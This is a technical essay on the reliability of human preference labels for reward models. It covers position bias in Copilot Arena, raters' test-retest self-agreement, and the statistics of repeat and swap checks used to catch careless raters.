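The strongest effect comes from programmers rather than paid raters. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for a popular code editor that shows two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other. Users press Tab to accept the top suggestion, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to ignore both. Each acceptance counts as a vote. The extension randomises which suggestion goes on top and shows both at the same time, so a faster model's suggestion doesn't appear first.

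Users chose the top suggestion in 86% of 11,604 votes. Model quality can't explain this split because the order was random, and there were too many votes for it to be chance. The log-odds are ln(86 / 14), or about 1.8, more than twice the bias of 0.79 estimated from the wine tasters. The true bias b is probably higher still, since the pairs must have varied in quality.

This b reflects more than reading order, because accepting the bottom suggestion takes an extra key and Tab is the usual key for accepting code. Chi and colleagues considered whether users were pressing Tab by reflex. The median time to accept was 6 seconds for the top suggestion, which they thought too long for a reflex, and 9 seconds for the bottom one.

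Six seconds is too long for a reflex, but a user could spend that time reading only the top suggestion. A further analysis by Chi and colleagues suggests that some did. Users who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two suggestions were more alike, as expected if they were comparing them closely. Among users who chose the top one, similarity made no such difference. This result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that the overall median of 7 seconds is a sign that users considered both suggestions.

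To estimate how common such skipping would have to be, suppose that every vote came either from a user who took the top suggestion without considering the other or from one who compared the two without bias. To reach 86%, the first group would have to supply 72% of the votes, with the remaining 28% splitting evenly between the two suggestions. Some users probably read both and still leaned toward the easier key, so 72% only illustrates how many votes might have involved no comparison.

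In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) reused data from Copilot Arena but kept only votes for the bottom suggestion, in case users had accepted the top one with little thought. In a sample of 30 code completions, users' votes matched the majority opinion of other annotators in 25 cases, which suggests that the users had paid attention to the code, although the sample is small. The filter discards 86% of the votes. It also selects for large margins between the two suggestions, because the pull toward the top is so strong that users who pick the bottom one usually have a clear reason to.

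For someone collecting data for a reward model, the 86% is better read as a reason to be careful about the form's design than as an estimate of how raters behave. Paid raters usually have to record a choice before they can move on, and both options take the same effort to select. A programmer is trying to finish a piece of work and may gain nothing from reading a second suggestion if the first is good enough. Swapping the keys for half the users would show how much of the effect comes from the shortcut and how much from the top position.

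Chi and colleagues ranked the models with a Bradley-Terry regression that coded the top model as +1 and the bottom one as −1 and had no intercept. Refitting the existing votes with an intercept would estimate b while adjusting for the strength of each model, much as Glickman's formula adjusts for the advantage of playing white in chess. The logs also contain a user ID for each vote. The 1,642 users averaged only about seven votes each, but the most active may have cast enough to show whether most people lean toward the top or a smaller group accepts the top suggestion nearly every time.

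## How often do raters contradict their own earlier choice?

Raters may choose differently when they see a pair again because the order of the responses has changed, but also because they care about different things that day or read less carefully. Few researchers have shown raters the same pairs of model responses again to measure how often their choices change. The most direct result comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response on 51 of them (68%).

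### Seventy-five pairs after three days

A model answered each participant's past ChatGPT queries twice, once using stored facts about the person's habits and recent activities and once without them. One person had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. Without the stored facts, the model listed reasons for each plan and asked what "them" meant. With the facts, it took the question to be about a film trilogy and recommended one film a night. The person found this answer slightly better, but could easily have preferred the more cautious one if asked later in the week.

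In the second session, raters saw the same two responses but not their earlier choice. The researchers counted a pair as consistent if the rater preferred the same response both times, even if the strength of that preference changed. They do not state whether each response stayed on the same side of the screen, so position bias could account for some of the inconsistency.

| Strength of first choice | Same response preferred again | Share | 95% interval |
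|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts as if the 75 judgments were independent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because only ten people made the judgments and one or two erratic raters could have lowered the total noticeably.

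As expected, raters were more consistent when their preference was strong, but the difference of 15 percentage points could be due to chance. A gap that large would appear in about one study in six even if strength made no difference. The researchers nevertheless cited the low consistency of the "slightly better" choices, where raters changed 12 of 29 answers, when they limited their tests of reward models to the "much better" ones. This left 291 of the 673 pairs with a stated preference.

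Strong preferences were also over-represented in the repeat test, making up 61% of the repeated pairs but only 43% of all stated preferences, assuming the 291 pairs include every "much better" choice. Weighting strong and weaker preferences by their shares of the full dataset lowers self-agreement from 68% to about 65%.

### Reversals and ties

None of the 75 pairs had been a tie in the first session, but people could answer "about the same" in the second, which could not match their earlier choice. This puts the chance level below 50%. In the main data, people called a tie 18% of the time. Someone who called ties at random at that rate, and otherwise flipped a coin, would repeat their earlier preference on 41% of pairs. The 58.6% for slight preferences is therefore further above chance than it would be if chance were 50%, although its interval still reaches down to 41%.

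The number of switches among the other 24 pairs also depends on how often people called ties in the second session. If they called ties as often as in the main data, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes would be moves to "about the same", and people would have switched to the other response on only 10 or 11 pairs, or about 14% of the total. If they called no ties, they switched on all 24, or 32%. After a switch, the two labels would train a reward model on chosen and rejected responses in opposite directions, but after a move to "about the same", developers who drop ties would only lose a pair.

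### What 68% implies about a single label

Suppose that a rater makes her usual choice on a pair with probability p each time, and that her two judgments are independent. She agrees with herself when she makes the usual choice twice or the unusual one twice, so

self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × self-agreement − 1)) / 2.

Self-agreement of 0.68 gives a p of 0.8, so about one label in five goes against the rater's usual choice, assuming she has the same p on every pair and calls no ties. This p corresponds to a margin d of 1.4. The same calculation gives a p of 0.85 and a margin of 1.7 for "much better" choices, and a p of 0.71 and a margin of 0.9 for "slightly better" ones.

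A different mixture of pairs could produce the same 68%. For example, raters might be completely certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would then agree with themselves on all of the certain pairs and half of the others, for a total of 68%. The average p would be only 0.68, because p is 0.5 for the pairs where they choose at random. For any mixture of margins that gives 68% self-agreement, the average p lies between 0.68 and 0.80.

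Ties would raise the estimate. If 13 or 14 of the changes were moves to "about the same", people repeated their choice on about 83% of the pairs where they picked a side both times. On those pairs, p could be as high as 0.91.

The difference between p and self-agreement affects how we should judge a reward model's accuracy. The researchers say their model's 72.8% accuracy on "much better" pairs approaches the test-retest consistency of 73.9%. But self-agreement compares two noisy labels, while accuracy compares a prediction with a single noisy label. A model that always predicted the person's usual choice could be right up to 85% of the time on these pairs, so the model may have more room to improve than the comparison with 73.9% suggests.

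### Similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in existing data instead of bringing raters back. They used two datasets of scores rather than pairwise choices. PRISM participants score responses from their own conversations with language models, and PluriHarms participants rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

To find comparable items, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how close two prompts were in meaning by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. They paired prompts that the same person had rated if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed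 by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar prompts | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages are hard to reconcile. A few people with many consistent pairs could pull the overall rate below the median, but a simpler explanation may be that the two figures describe different sets of pairs. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The median of 56.4% seems to describe this larger pool, as does the average score difference of 23.7 points. If only 19.9% of pairs had differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have needed an average difference of about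 60 points to produce that figure, but the average was 35 in the 44 inconsistent pairs where the prompt, response and model were all the same.

Many of the PRISM pairs contained two different responses, so giving them different scores was not a contradiction. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. PRISM participants score several responses to the same message, so the larger pool probably consists mostly of pairs of different responses to the same prompt. That would explain why more than half of its scores differ so much.

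The 65 pairs with identical responses are real contradictions. One person gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. If all 547 consistent pairs also had identical responses, the 65 would make up 11% of the repeats, and if some did not, the rate would be higher. People may have scored some of the identical responses seconds apart, with both on the screen. Some of the repeated messages read like mid-conversation replies, which people are unlikely to have typed twice. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, describe the 44 pairs from the same model as scores from different occasions.

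The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from about 100 people and only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of these prompt pairs equivalent, and in each of the other four they expected people to find one prompt more harmful. In one of those four, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the other asked which personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51. The researchers' results for each pair imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, people rated the prompt expected to be more harmful more than 15 points higher.

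The three equivalent pairs provide a fairer test. On these, people's scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. The cause of the differences seems to vary. Two requests for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor had average scores of 80 and 65, so people on average found one wording more harmful. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, yet more than a third of people scored them over 15 points apart. Those differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the average. The gap between the reactor requests would remain however many people rated them.

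We can't use any of these percentages to calculate how often raters repeat their choice between two responses. A rater who scores two responses 80 and 60 on one day and 60 and 40 on another has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same response. If her scores change from 52 and 50 to 50 and 52, she has moved each by only 2 points but reversed her preference.

### What a repeated label measures

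Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts. In their notation, the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

where μⱼ is the item's true value, βⱼ is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the rater's lasting tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ is situational noise, such as the effect of tiredness or distraction. When the same rater labels the same item again, only the noise changes. If we subtract one label from the other, the first three terms cancel. A rater who lacks medical knowledge might therefore mark a true claim about vitamin D false every time, and her self-agreement would be perfect.

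Self-agreement is harder to interpret for comparisons because the rater records a choice, not a number. Both noise and position bias mostly reverse choices between responses of similar quality, so high self-agreement may only mean that the pairs were easy.

Language models can also be consistent without matching what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, picked the same response in both orders on 78% of the "much better" pairs. On those pairs, it agreed with the user's choice only 60% of the time.

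### Repeats in language annotation

Machine translation is the only area of language processing where researchers measure self-agreement with some regularity. It accounts for more than half of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found in their review, and most of these measured how consistently people evaluated translations. This is the older work most similar to response comparison, because evaluators often judge several translations of the same sentence, none of which is the single correct one. Researchers who gave a reason for repeating items usually wanted to check the quality of the work or the consistency of the annotators, and none suggested that inconsistency might itself be informative.

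In Abercrombie and colleagues' own experiment, two of the four text-labelling tasks had two possible labels and two had three, so the raw percentages aren't directly comparable. James gives a simple correction called Bennett's S, which assumes that someone answering at random would use each label equally often:

S = 1 − k(1 − Pₒ) / (k − 1),

where k is the number of possible labels and Pₒ is the observed agreement. Applied to the four tasks, it gives these values:

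| Task | Possible labels | Self-agreement | Between-rater agreement | S, same rater | S, different raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Does a pronoun refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.59 | 0.38 |

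After the correction, people are least consistent when judging offensive language, not sentiment. The gap between self-agreement and between-rater agreement is largest when they judge what one sentence implies about another, a task researchers usually regard as objective. On that task, people seem to have applied standards that were fairly stable but differed from person to person.

For a choice between two responses, self-agreement of 68% gives an S of 0.36, lower than in any of these tasks. The ten ChatGPT users' result looks even worse because they had only three days between sessions, while the 16 annotators had two weeks. However, some of the users' changes may have been ties, and both groups were small. Both studies also included only people who came back, who may have been more conscientious than those who didn't. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 30 people who started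 did not finish.

### Margin, ties and delay

The margin has a strong effect on self-agreement, but most of it appears when the margin is already fairly large. If a rater has no position bias and judges the pair afresh each time, self-agreement rises as follows:

| Margin d | Makes her usual choice | Agrees with herself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
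| 3 | 95% | 91% |

A rater with a margin of 0.5 has a real preference, but she agrees with herself barely more often than someone flipping a coin would. Researchers would need many repeats to tell the two apart. The table also implies that self-agreement depends heavily on which pairs a project collects. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model screened 100 pairs for each person and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences. A random selection would probably have contained more close pairs and more changed choices.

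A tie option can raise or lower self-agreement. In the first session, raters tend to call ties on the closest pairs. If researchers then repeat only the pairs with a stated preference, as they did here, the remaining pairs are easier and self-agreement rises. A tie in the second session lowers self-agreement if researchers count it as a change. Forcing a choice in both sessions would avoid the question of how to count ties, but it would also bring back the pairs on which raters see no difference.

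The delay between sessions affects how much raters remember. Suppose that a rater remembers 20% of her earlier choices and repeats them, and judges the other pairs afresh with self-agreement of 60%. Her measured self-agreement would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. The ChatGPT users may well have remembered some of their choices after three days, especially because the questions were their own. Memory is a more serious problem when a pair returns within the hour. Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed 56 papers, 15 of which did not give enough detail to work out the interval. In most of the others, raters saw the repeated items within the same session.

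Two of the reviewed studies directly tested the effect of delay, and in both, people were less consistent after longer gaps. In 2010, Li and colleagues had people match words in a text with words in its translation and compared gaps of one week, two weeks and one month. In 2017, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared ratings that people repeated after gaps ranging from a few minutes to a few days. Either fading memory or a real change in people's standards or opinions would produce this decline. To separate the two, researchers could ask people in the second session whether they remember each pair, then compare self-agreement on the remembered pairs and the rest.

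### Subject matter and training

People seem to judge some subjects more consistently than others. In PluriHarms, 89% of people gave two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives scores within 15 points of each other, compared with 58% for the reactor requests. Part of this difference comes from the scale. The Goldman Sachs questions had an average harm score of only 6, and someone who finds both questions harmless will score both near the bottom. The equivalent in pairwise comparisons is a pair in which one response is plainly better.

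Personal characteristics appear to matter less. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographics, ideology, psychology and behaviour explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. The annotators in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment also had very similar levels of self-agreement, although 16 people are too few to rule out a small unreliable group. If these results carry over to comparisons, developers could not improve consistency much by recruiting people with a particular background.

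Training might help more, but none of these studies compared trained raters with untrained ones. The nearest evidence is *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a study of one expert reader who had also written the labelling scheme. The reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven plot functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The reader did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart.

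| Myth | Kappa for segment boundaries | Kappa for labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Inanna and Enki* | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| *Inanna's Descent* | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| *Gudea Cylinders* | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The reader divided the texts in much the same places each time but often gave the segments different functions. Unfamiliarity with the categories can't explain this, because the reader had invented them. The disagreements were not concentrated in a few difficult passages. In two of the myths, the reader tended to assign a similar sequence of functions each time but start it one step earlier or later.

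Shvets argues that the long gaps between sessions cannot explain the difference between boundaries and labels, because the gaps were the same for both. This follows only if time affects both equally. The reader could have remembered where a scene began after forgetting which of seven abstract labels they had given it. The study is also weak evidence about raters in general, because it covers one person doing an unusual task.

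Still, it raises the possibility that a rater notices the same differences each time, such as one answer being longer and the other more cautious, but changes her mind about which matters more. Researchers could test this with pairs of responses. If it is true, training her to spot differences would do little to make her choices more consistent. Instructions on how to weigh length against caution might help more, although her labels would then partly reflect the developer's priorities instead of her own.

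## How are swapped and repeated pairs used to check raters, and how many are needed?

Repeated pairs can show how consistent raters are as a group, but developers often want to know whether a particular rater is reading the responses. Most preference pairs have no correct answer to check her choices against, but developers can compare them with her own earlier choices. Survey designers have long used this method. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn it into a monitoring scheme and ask how many repeats it needs.

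### Setting up the check

1. Draw the pairs to repeat at random from those the rater will label. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a rater with N pairs to label receives N + n, because n of them appear twice.
2. Mix the repeats with new pairs, and don't show the rater her earlier choice or tell her which pairs are repeats.
3. Choose a delay long enough for her to forget most of the first showing.
4. For each repeat, decide at random whether to keep the order or swap the two responses.
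5. For each rater, calculate the share of repeats on which she chose the same response, with separate figures for the two orders.

Results can mislead if the repeated items aren't chosen at random. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. The annotators may have come to share a standard between the two rounds. However, the researchers grouped these texts by the gap between the two first scores, in narrow bands such as 24 to 26 points. If they also selected the texts this way, the selection could explain part of the result. A large gap often means that one of the first scores was a slip. Such slips weaken each annotator's correlation with their earlier scores but don't affect the correlation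 between the new scores.

The number of repeats limits how precisely one rater's consistency can be measured. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators received 50 texts they had already seen, mixed with 100 new ones. The researchers found similar self-agreement in three annotators who saw automatic suggestions and two who didn't, and concluded that the suggestions had not changed their decisions much. For a choice between two responses, 50 repeats would be too few to detect a modest difference in self-agreement, because the margin of error for a rater who repeats 80% of her choices is about 11 percentage points.

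The result of a swap check also depends on how agreement is scored. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a check in which people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They rated the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, and every new rating was within one point of the old one. That is a good result, but a one-point margin is lenient, since two ratings picked at random from the scale would be this close 52% of the time.

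The same study included pairs of identical responses to see whether people recognised them. If a preference form has a tie option, a rater who reads both responses should choose it for these pairs. Without that option, identical pairs show whether raters favour one slot, as the stockings did, although a rater who notices the duplication will know it is a test.

### Memory and delay

When raters remember their earlier choices and repeat them, their self-agreement rises and they become harder to tell apart. Suppose one rater would repeat 95% of her choices if she judged every pair afresh, and another would repeat 86%. If both remember and repeat their choices on 30% of the pairs, their self-agreement rises to 96.5% and 90.2%, and the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 6.3.

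Liu and colleagues treat a rater who perfectly remembers her preferences as the ideal case. This makes sense if the purpose is to find careless raters, because a rater who remembers what her preferred response said must have read it, though she could remember clicking on the left without having read either response. A remembered choice is of little use for learning whether a preference is stable, since the rater may repeat her old answer even if she would now judge the pair differently.

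A longer delay before repeating a pair reduces the effect of memory, but it also gives the rater more time to change her mind or get better at the task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) looks for this kind of learning by comparing each rater's labels on the same texts before and after the main round of work. Low self-agreement here could mean that the rater has improved.

A third showing would help to separate lasting changes from chance. If a rater's choices vary only by chance, her choices in any two of the three showings should agree equally often. If she changed her standard between the first and second showings, her choices in those two should agree less often than her choices in the second and third. The gaps between showings should be equal, so that she has as much time to forget her first choice as her second.

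Some researchers use the second session to have raters review earlier labels instead of labelling the items again. In the data that Chew and colleagues analysed, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, though some of that difference may arise because ambiguity was measured from the annotations themselves. Yet the odds that annotators rejected their own earlier label were about a third lower on ambiguous items. When several answers are defensible, it is easier to accept an earlier one that comes with an explanation than to arrive at it again. Asking a rater to compare the responses again is therefore a stricter test than asking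 whether her earlier choice was reasonable.

### Why swapping hardly lowers self-agreement

Let q₁ be the probability that a rater chooses response 1 when it comes first, and q₂ the probability that she chooses it when it comes second. If half the repeat checks use each order and she judges every showing independently, her self-agreement on repeat checks is

½[q₁² + (1 − q₁)²] + ½[q₂² + (1 − q₂)²].

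On swap checks, it is

q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (q₁ − q₂)². If a rater chooses response 1 in 80% of cases when it comes first and 70% when it comes second, she agrees with herself on 63% of repeat checks and 62% of swap checks. This 10-point order effect makes her self-agreement only one percentage point lower on swap checks than on repeat checks, and a 30-point effect would make it nine points lower.

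Comparing self-agreement on the two checks is therefore a very inefficient way to find a moderate position bias. A researcher would need about 37,000 repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 63% and 62% at the 5% significance level. The share of choices that go to the first slot is much more sensitive. With random order, it equals ½ + (q₁ − q₂)/2, so a 10-point shift raises it from 50% to 55%. Detecting that increase takes about 780 ordinary labels and no repeats. The analyst can also detect the bias from swapped pairs by counting how often the rater chose each slot twice. In this example, the rater would choose the first slot twice on 24% of swapped pairs and the second slot twice on 14%, and about 300 swapped pairs would be enough to detect the imbalance.

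*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used a pooled test of this kind on preference judgments and found no significant bias toward either slot (p = 0.593). Pooling adds statistical power, but opposite biases cancel out. If being on the left raised a response's chance of being chosen by 40 points for half the raters and lowered it by 40 points for the other half, the pooled share would still be 50%, while each rater's own share would be 70% or 30%. Self-agreement would still be 16 points lower on swap checks than on repeat checks, because that gap depends on the square of each rater's shift, which is positive for both groups.

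Both checks are necessary. Repeat checks show how much inconsistency to expect on swap checks from chance alone, but they would miss a rater who always picks the left response, since she would make the same choice each time. Swap checks would detect her because she would pick a different response whenever the order was reversed.

### A model of careful and careless choices

In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater gives a pair her full attention with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Even an attentive rater may change her mind, so the model includes a second probability, δ, that her second choice on such a pair is no better than a random guess. Half of those guesses match her first choice by luck, which means that she contradicts herself on δ/2 of the pairs she judges carefully. Her self-agreement is therefore

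η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

Suppose δ is 0.1. A rater who is always careful agrees with herself on 95% of repeats, while a rater who flips a coin on one pair in five (η = 0.8) agrees with herself on 86%. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of error each way, a company needs about

[1.645 × (√(0.95 × 0.05) + √(0.86 × 0.14)) / (0.95 − 0.86)]² ≈ 107 repeats,

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. The pass mark would be 98 matching choices out of 107. With only 20 repeats and a pass mark of 18, the careful rater would pass 92% of the time, but the careless one would also pass 46% of the time.

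A company that tested 50 careful raters with 107 repeats each would still wrongly fail two or three of them. Estimating the consistency of the whole group takes fewer repeats per rater. With 20 repeats from each of 50 raters, the margin of error for the group's average would be about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more if raters differ widely.

The model seems to assume that a rater who is careless about a pair the first time is also careless the second time. If her lapses were independent, she would judge a pair carefully both times with probability η², and the rater with η of 0.8 would agree with herself on only 79% of repeats. Catching her would take fewer repeats, about 41, but the original formula would put her η at 0.64 instead of 0.8.

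### Checking against an expert

The usual alternative is for an expert to judge some of the same pairs. Let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers response 1 and pₑ the probability that the expert does. Liu and colleagues show that the rater and the expert agree with probability ½ + cη/2, where

c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), averaged over the pairs.

If p is 0.7 and pₑ is 0.8, c is only 0.24. A fully careful rater would then match the expert on 62% of pairs, and the rater who guesses on one pair in five would match on 59.6%. Telling them apart would take about 4,500 inspected pairs.

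A more sophisticated test could do better, for example by giving more weight to pairs with a clear favourite. Liu and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the errors of any such test, including one given the true preference probability for every pair. On three of the four datasets they examined, the test would still need roughly 100 to 500 inspected pairs to reduce its errors to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear favourite. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to inspect a few hundred of them every week, which has little advantage over paying the expert to label the data.

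These figures come from calculations, not from experts at work. The preference probabilities came from reward models for two of the datasets, from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, and from human scores only for HelpSteer. Real experts don't know the true probabilities, so they would probably need more pairs than calculated.

According to the model, a self-consistency check is more informative per pair than an expert check when 1 − δ is greater than c, meaning that raters agree with themselves more than with the expert. The required number of pairs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of 1 − δ for the self-consistency check and of c for the expert check. In Abercrombie and colleagues' task on offensive text, 1 − δ would be about 0.49 and c about 0.37 if everyone was careful and another rater stood in for the expert. The self-consistency check would then need a little over half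 as many pairs, a useful saving but much smaller than in the example with 107 and 4,500 pairs.

### Careful raters with difficult pairs

The number of repeats needed depends heavily on δ. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 in their main calculation of the benefits to a company and tried values up to 0.20. The test-retest figures in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* point to a much higher value. If its ten participants were always careful, their self-agreement of 68% implies a δ of 0.64, or perhaps 0.34 if ties are left out. The study's researchers had already removed 151 of 972 judgments from the main data because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

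| δ | Self-agreement, always careful | Self-agreement, guesses on one pair in five | Repeats needed per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 89% | about 50 |
| 0.10 | 95% | 86% | 107 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 82% | about 200 |
| 0.34 | 83% | 76% | about 400 |
| 0.64 | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |

The last two rows would be impractical for most projects. A company also can't work out δ from the repeats, because self-agreement depends only on the product η(1 − δ). Self-agreement of 86% could come from a rater with η of 0.8 and δ of 0.1, or from one who reads every pair carefully and has a δ of 0.28. The second rater may have received harder pairs.

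For a careful rater with no position bias who chooses her usual response with probability p each time, δ equals 4p(1 − p). δ is 1 when the two responses seem equally good to her and 0.79 when her margin d is 1. The δ of 0.1 in the worked example requires a margin of about 3.6, at which she chooses the same response 97% of the time. If the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were always careful, δ would be 0.52 for choices they first called "much better" and 0.83 for those they first called "slightly better".

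This weakens one of the main advantages Liu and colleagues claim for self-consistency checks, that their performance depends on δ but not on how divided people are over each pair. In their calculations, the advantage over expert checks was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most preference probabilities were close to 50%. If those even splits come from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, δ could still be low and the advantage would be real. But if most raters see little difference between the responses, δ would be close to 1, and a careful rater would score about the same as someone choosing at random.

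Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that carelessness doesn't fully explain inconsistency. They report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and respond consistently to unambiguous items.

A better design can partly separate careless raters from difficult pairs. If several raters receive the same repeated pairs, a company can compare them on equally hard work. Chew and colleagues warn that item effects and rater effects are difficult to separate when there are few repeats and little overlap between raters. The company could also add pairs with an obvious favourite, where δ should be near zero. A rater who agrees with herself on 90% of those and 70% of the others would have an η of 0.8 and, on the harder pairs, a δ of 0.5. This assumes that she is equally careful with both kinds, which may not be true if she gives up on long or technical responses.

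Records of how raters read could also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among annotators who disagreed, while re-reading was more common among those who agreed. The paper compared different annotators, but similar records might distinguish a rater who changed her choice after long hesitation from one who barely looked at the responses.

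### Paying for consistency

Liu and colleagues also consider using self-agreement to set pay. In their economic model, the company can't see how careful a rater is, and she chooses her level of care by weighing effort against pay. The company could offer a bonus for reaching a pass mark or pay in proportion to the share of matching choices. Either way, some of her pay depends on luck, so the company has to compensate a rater who dislikes risk.

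More repeats reduce the role of luck, and they do so faster with proportional pay than with a bonus. The company does worse than it would if it could observe care directly, but this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n with proportional pay and 1/√(n log n) with a bonus, where n is the number of repeats. Going from 100 repeats to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 25% of its previous size with proportional pay and about 44% with a bonus.

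These results assume that a careless rater flips a coin. Once her pay depends on consistency, she has a reason to follow a simple rule instead:

| How the rater chooses | Repeat check | Swap check | Share of choices for the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads both, picks her usual response 80% of the time | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| Always picks the left response | 100% | 0% | 100% |
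| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% | about 50% |

A rater who always picks the left response passes every repeat check, but swap checks and slot shares expose the habit immediately. One who always picks the longer response passes all three tests and barely has to read. Under proportional pay, this rater would earn more than one who reads everything and sometimes changes her mind. An honest rater who recognises a repeat would also have a financial reason to stick with her earlier choice, even if she now thinks it was wrong.

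A small expert check can catch fixed rules that self-consistency checks miss. The company could include pairs in which the longer response is plainly worse, for example because it repeats itself or gets a fact wrong. A rater who always picks the longer response would fail nearly all of them, so about a dozen pairs would be enough. This takes much less expert time than inspecting a random sample, because the pairs have clear answers. However, each rule that raters might adopt, such as favouring bullet points or a friendly opening, needs its own set.

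A rater may also follow a fixed rule sincerely. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater may take "helpful" to mean informative when the company meant emotionally supportive, and apply that reading every time. She would pass repeat and swap checks without being careless. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same items.

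## What happens to preference data when inconsistent labels are dropped, corrected or weighted?

Repeat or swap checks identify pairs on which a rater gave contradictory labels. The simplest way to handle these pairs is to drop them with a consistency filter. This removes some careless labels, but it also changes the share of remaining labels that favors each response, and a reward model learns its scores from those shares.

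The formulas below are derived from a model of the rater, not measured. In this model, a rater with margin d and position bias b chooses response 1 with probability σ(d + b) when it comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second. She judges each showing of a pair independently, and d and b stay the same each time. Unless stated otherwise, she can't call a tie.

### Random order without a filter

Suppose that a developer shows pairs in random order and keeps every label. Half the labels come from each order, so the average share for response 1 is

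½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)].

With a margin of 0.4, a rater without position bias would choose response 1 in 59.9% of comparisons. If her position bias b is 0.2, she chooses it 64.6% of the time when it comes first and 55.0% when it comes second, an average of 59.8%. If b is 1, she chooses it 80.2% of the time when it comes first and 35.4% when it comes second, an average of 57.8%.

Random order therefore stops the bias from favouring either response, but the bias still pulls the labels toward an even split. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give the exact size of this pull. They studied language models that act as judges, but the algebra is the same for people. Averaging over the two orders multiplies the distance from 50% by

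(1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²), where t = tanh(b/2) and u = tanh(d/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any number into one between −1 and 1. When the responses are close in quality, u is near 0 and the factor is approximately 1 − t². *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that t is the share of choices for the first slot minus the share for the second when the responses are equally good. When b is 0.2, that split is 55% to 45%, so t is 0.10 and the log-odds on close pairs shrink by only 1%. If the 86% to 14% split in Copilot Arena applied to equally good suggestions, t would be 0.72, and the log-odds on close pairs would shrink to about half their true size.

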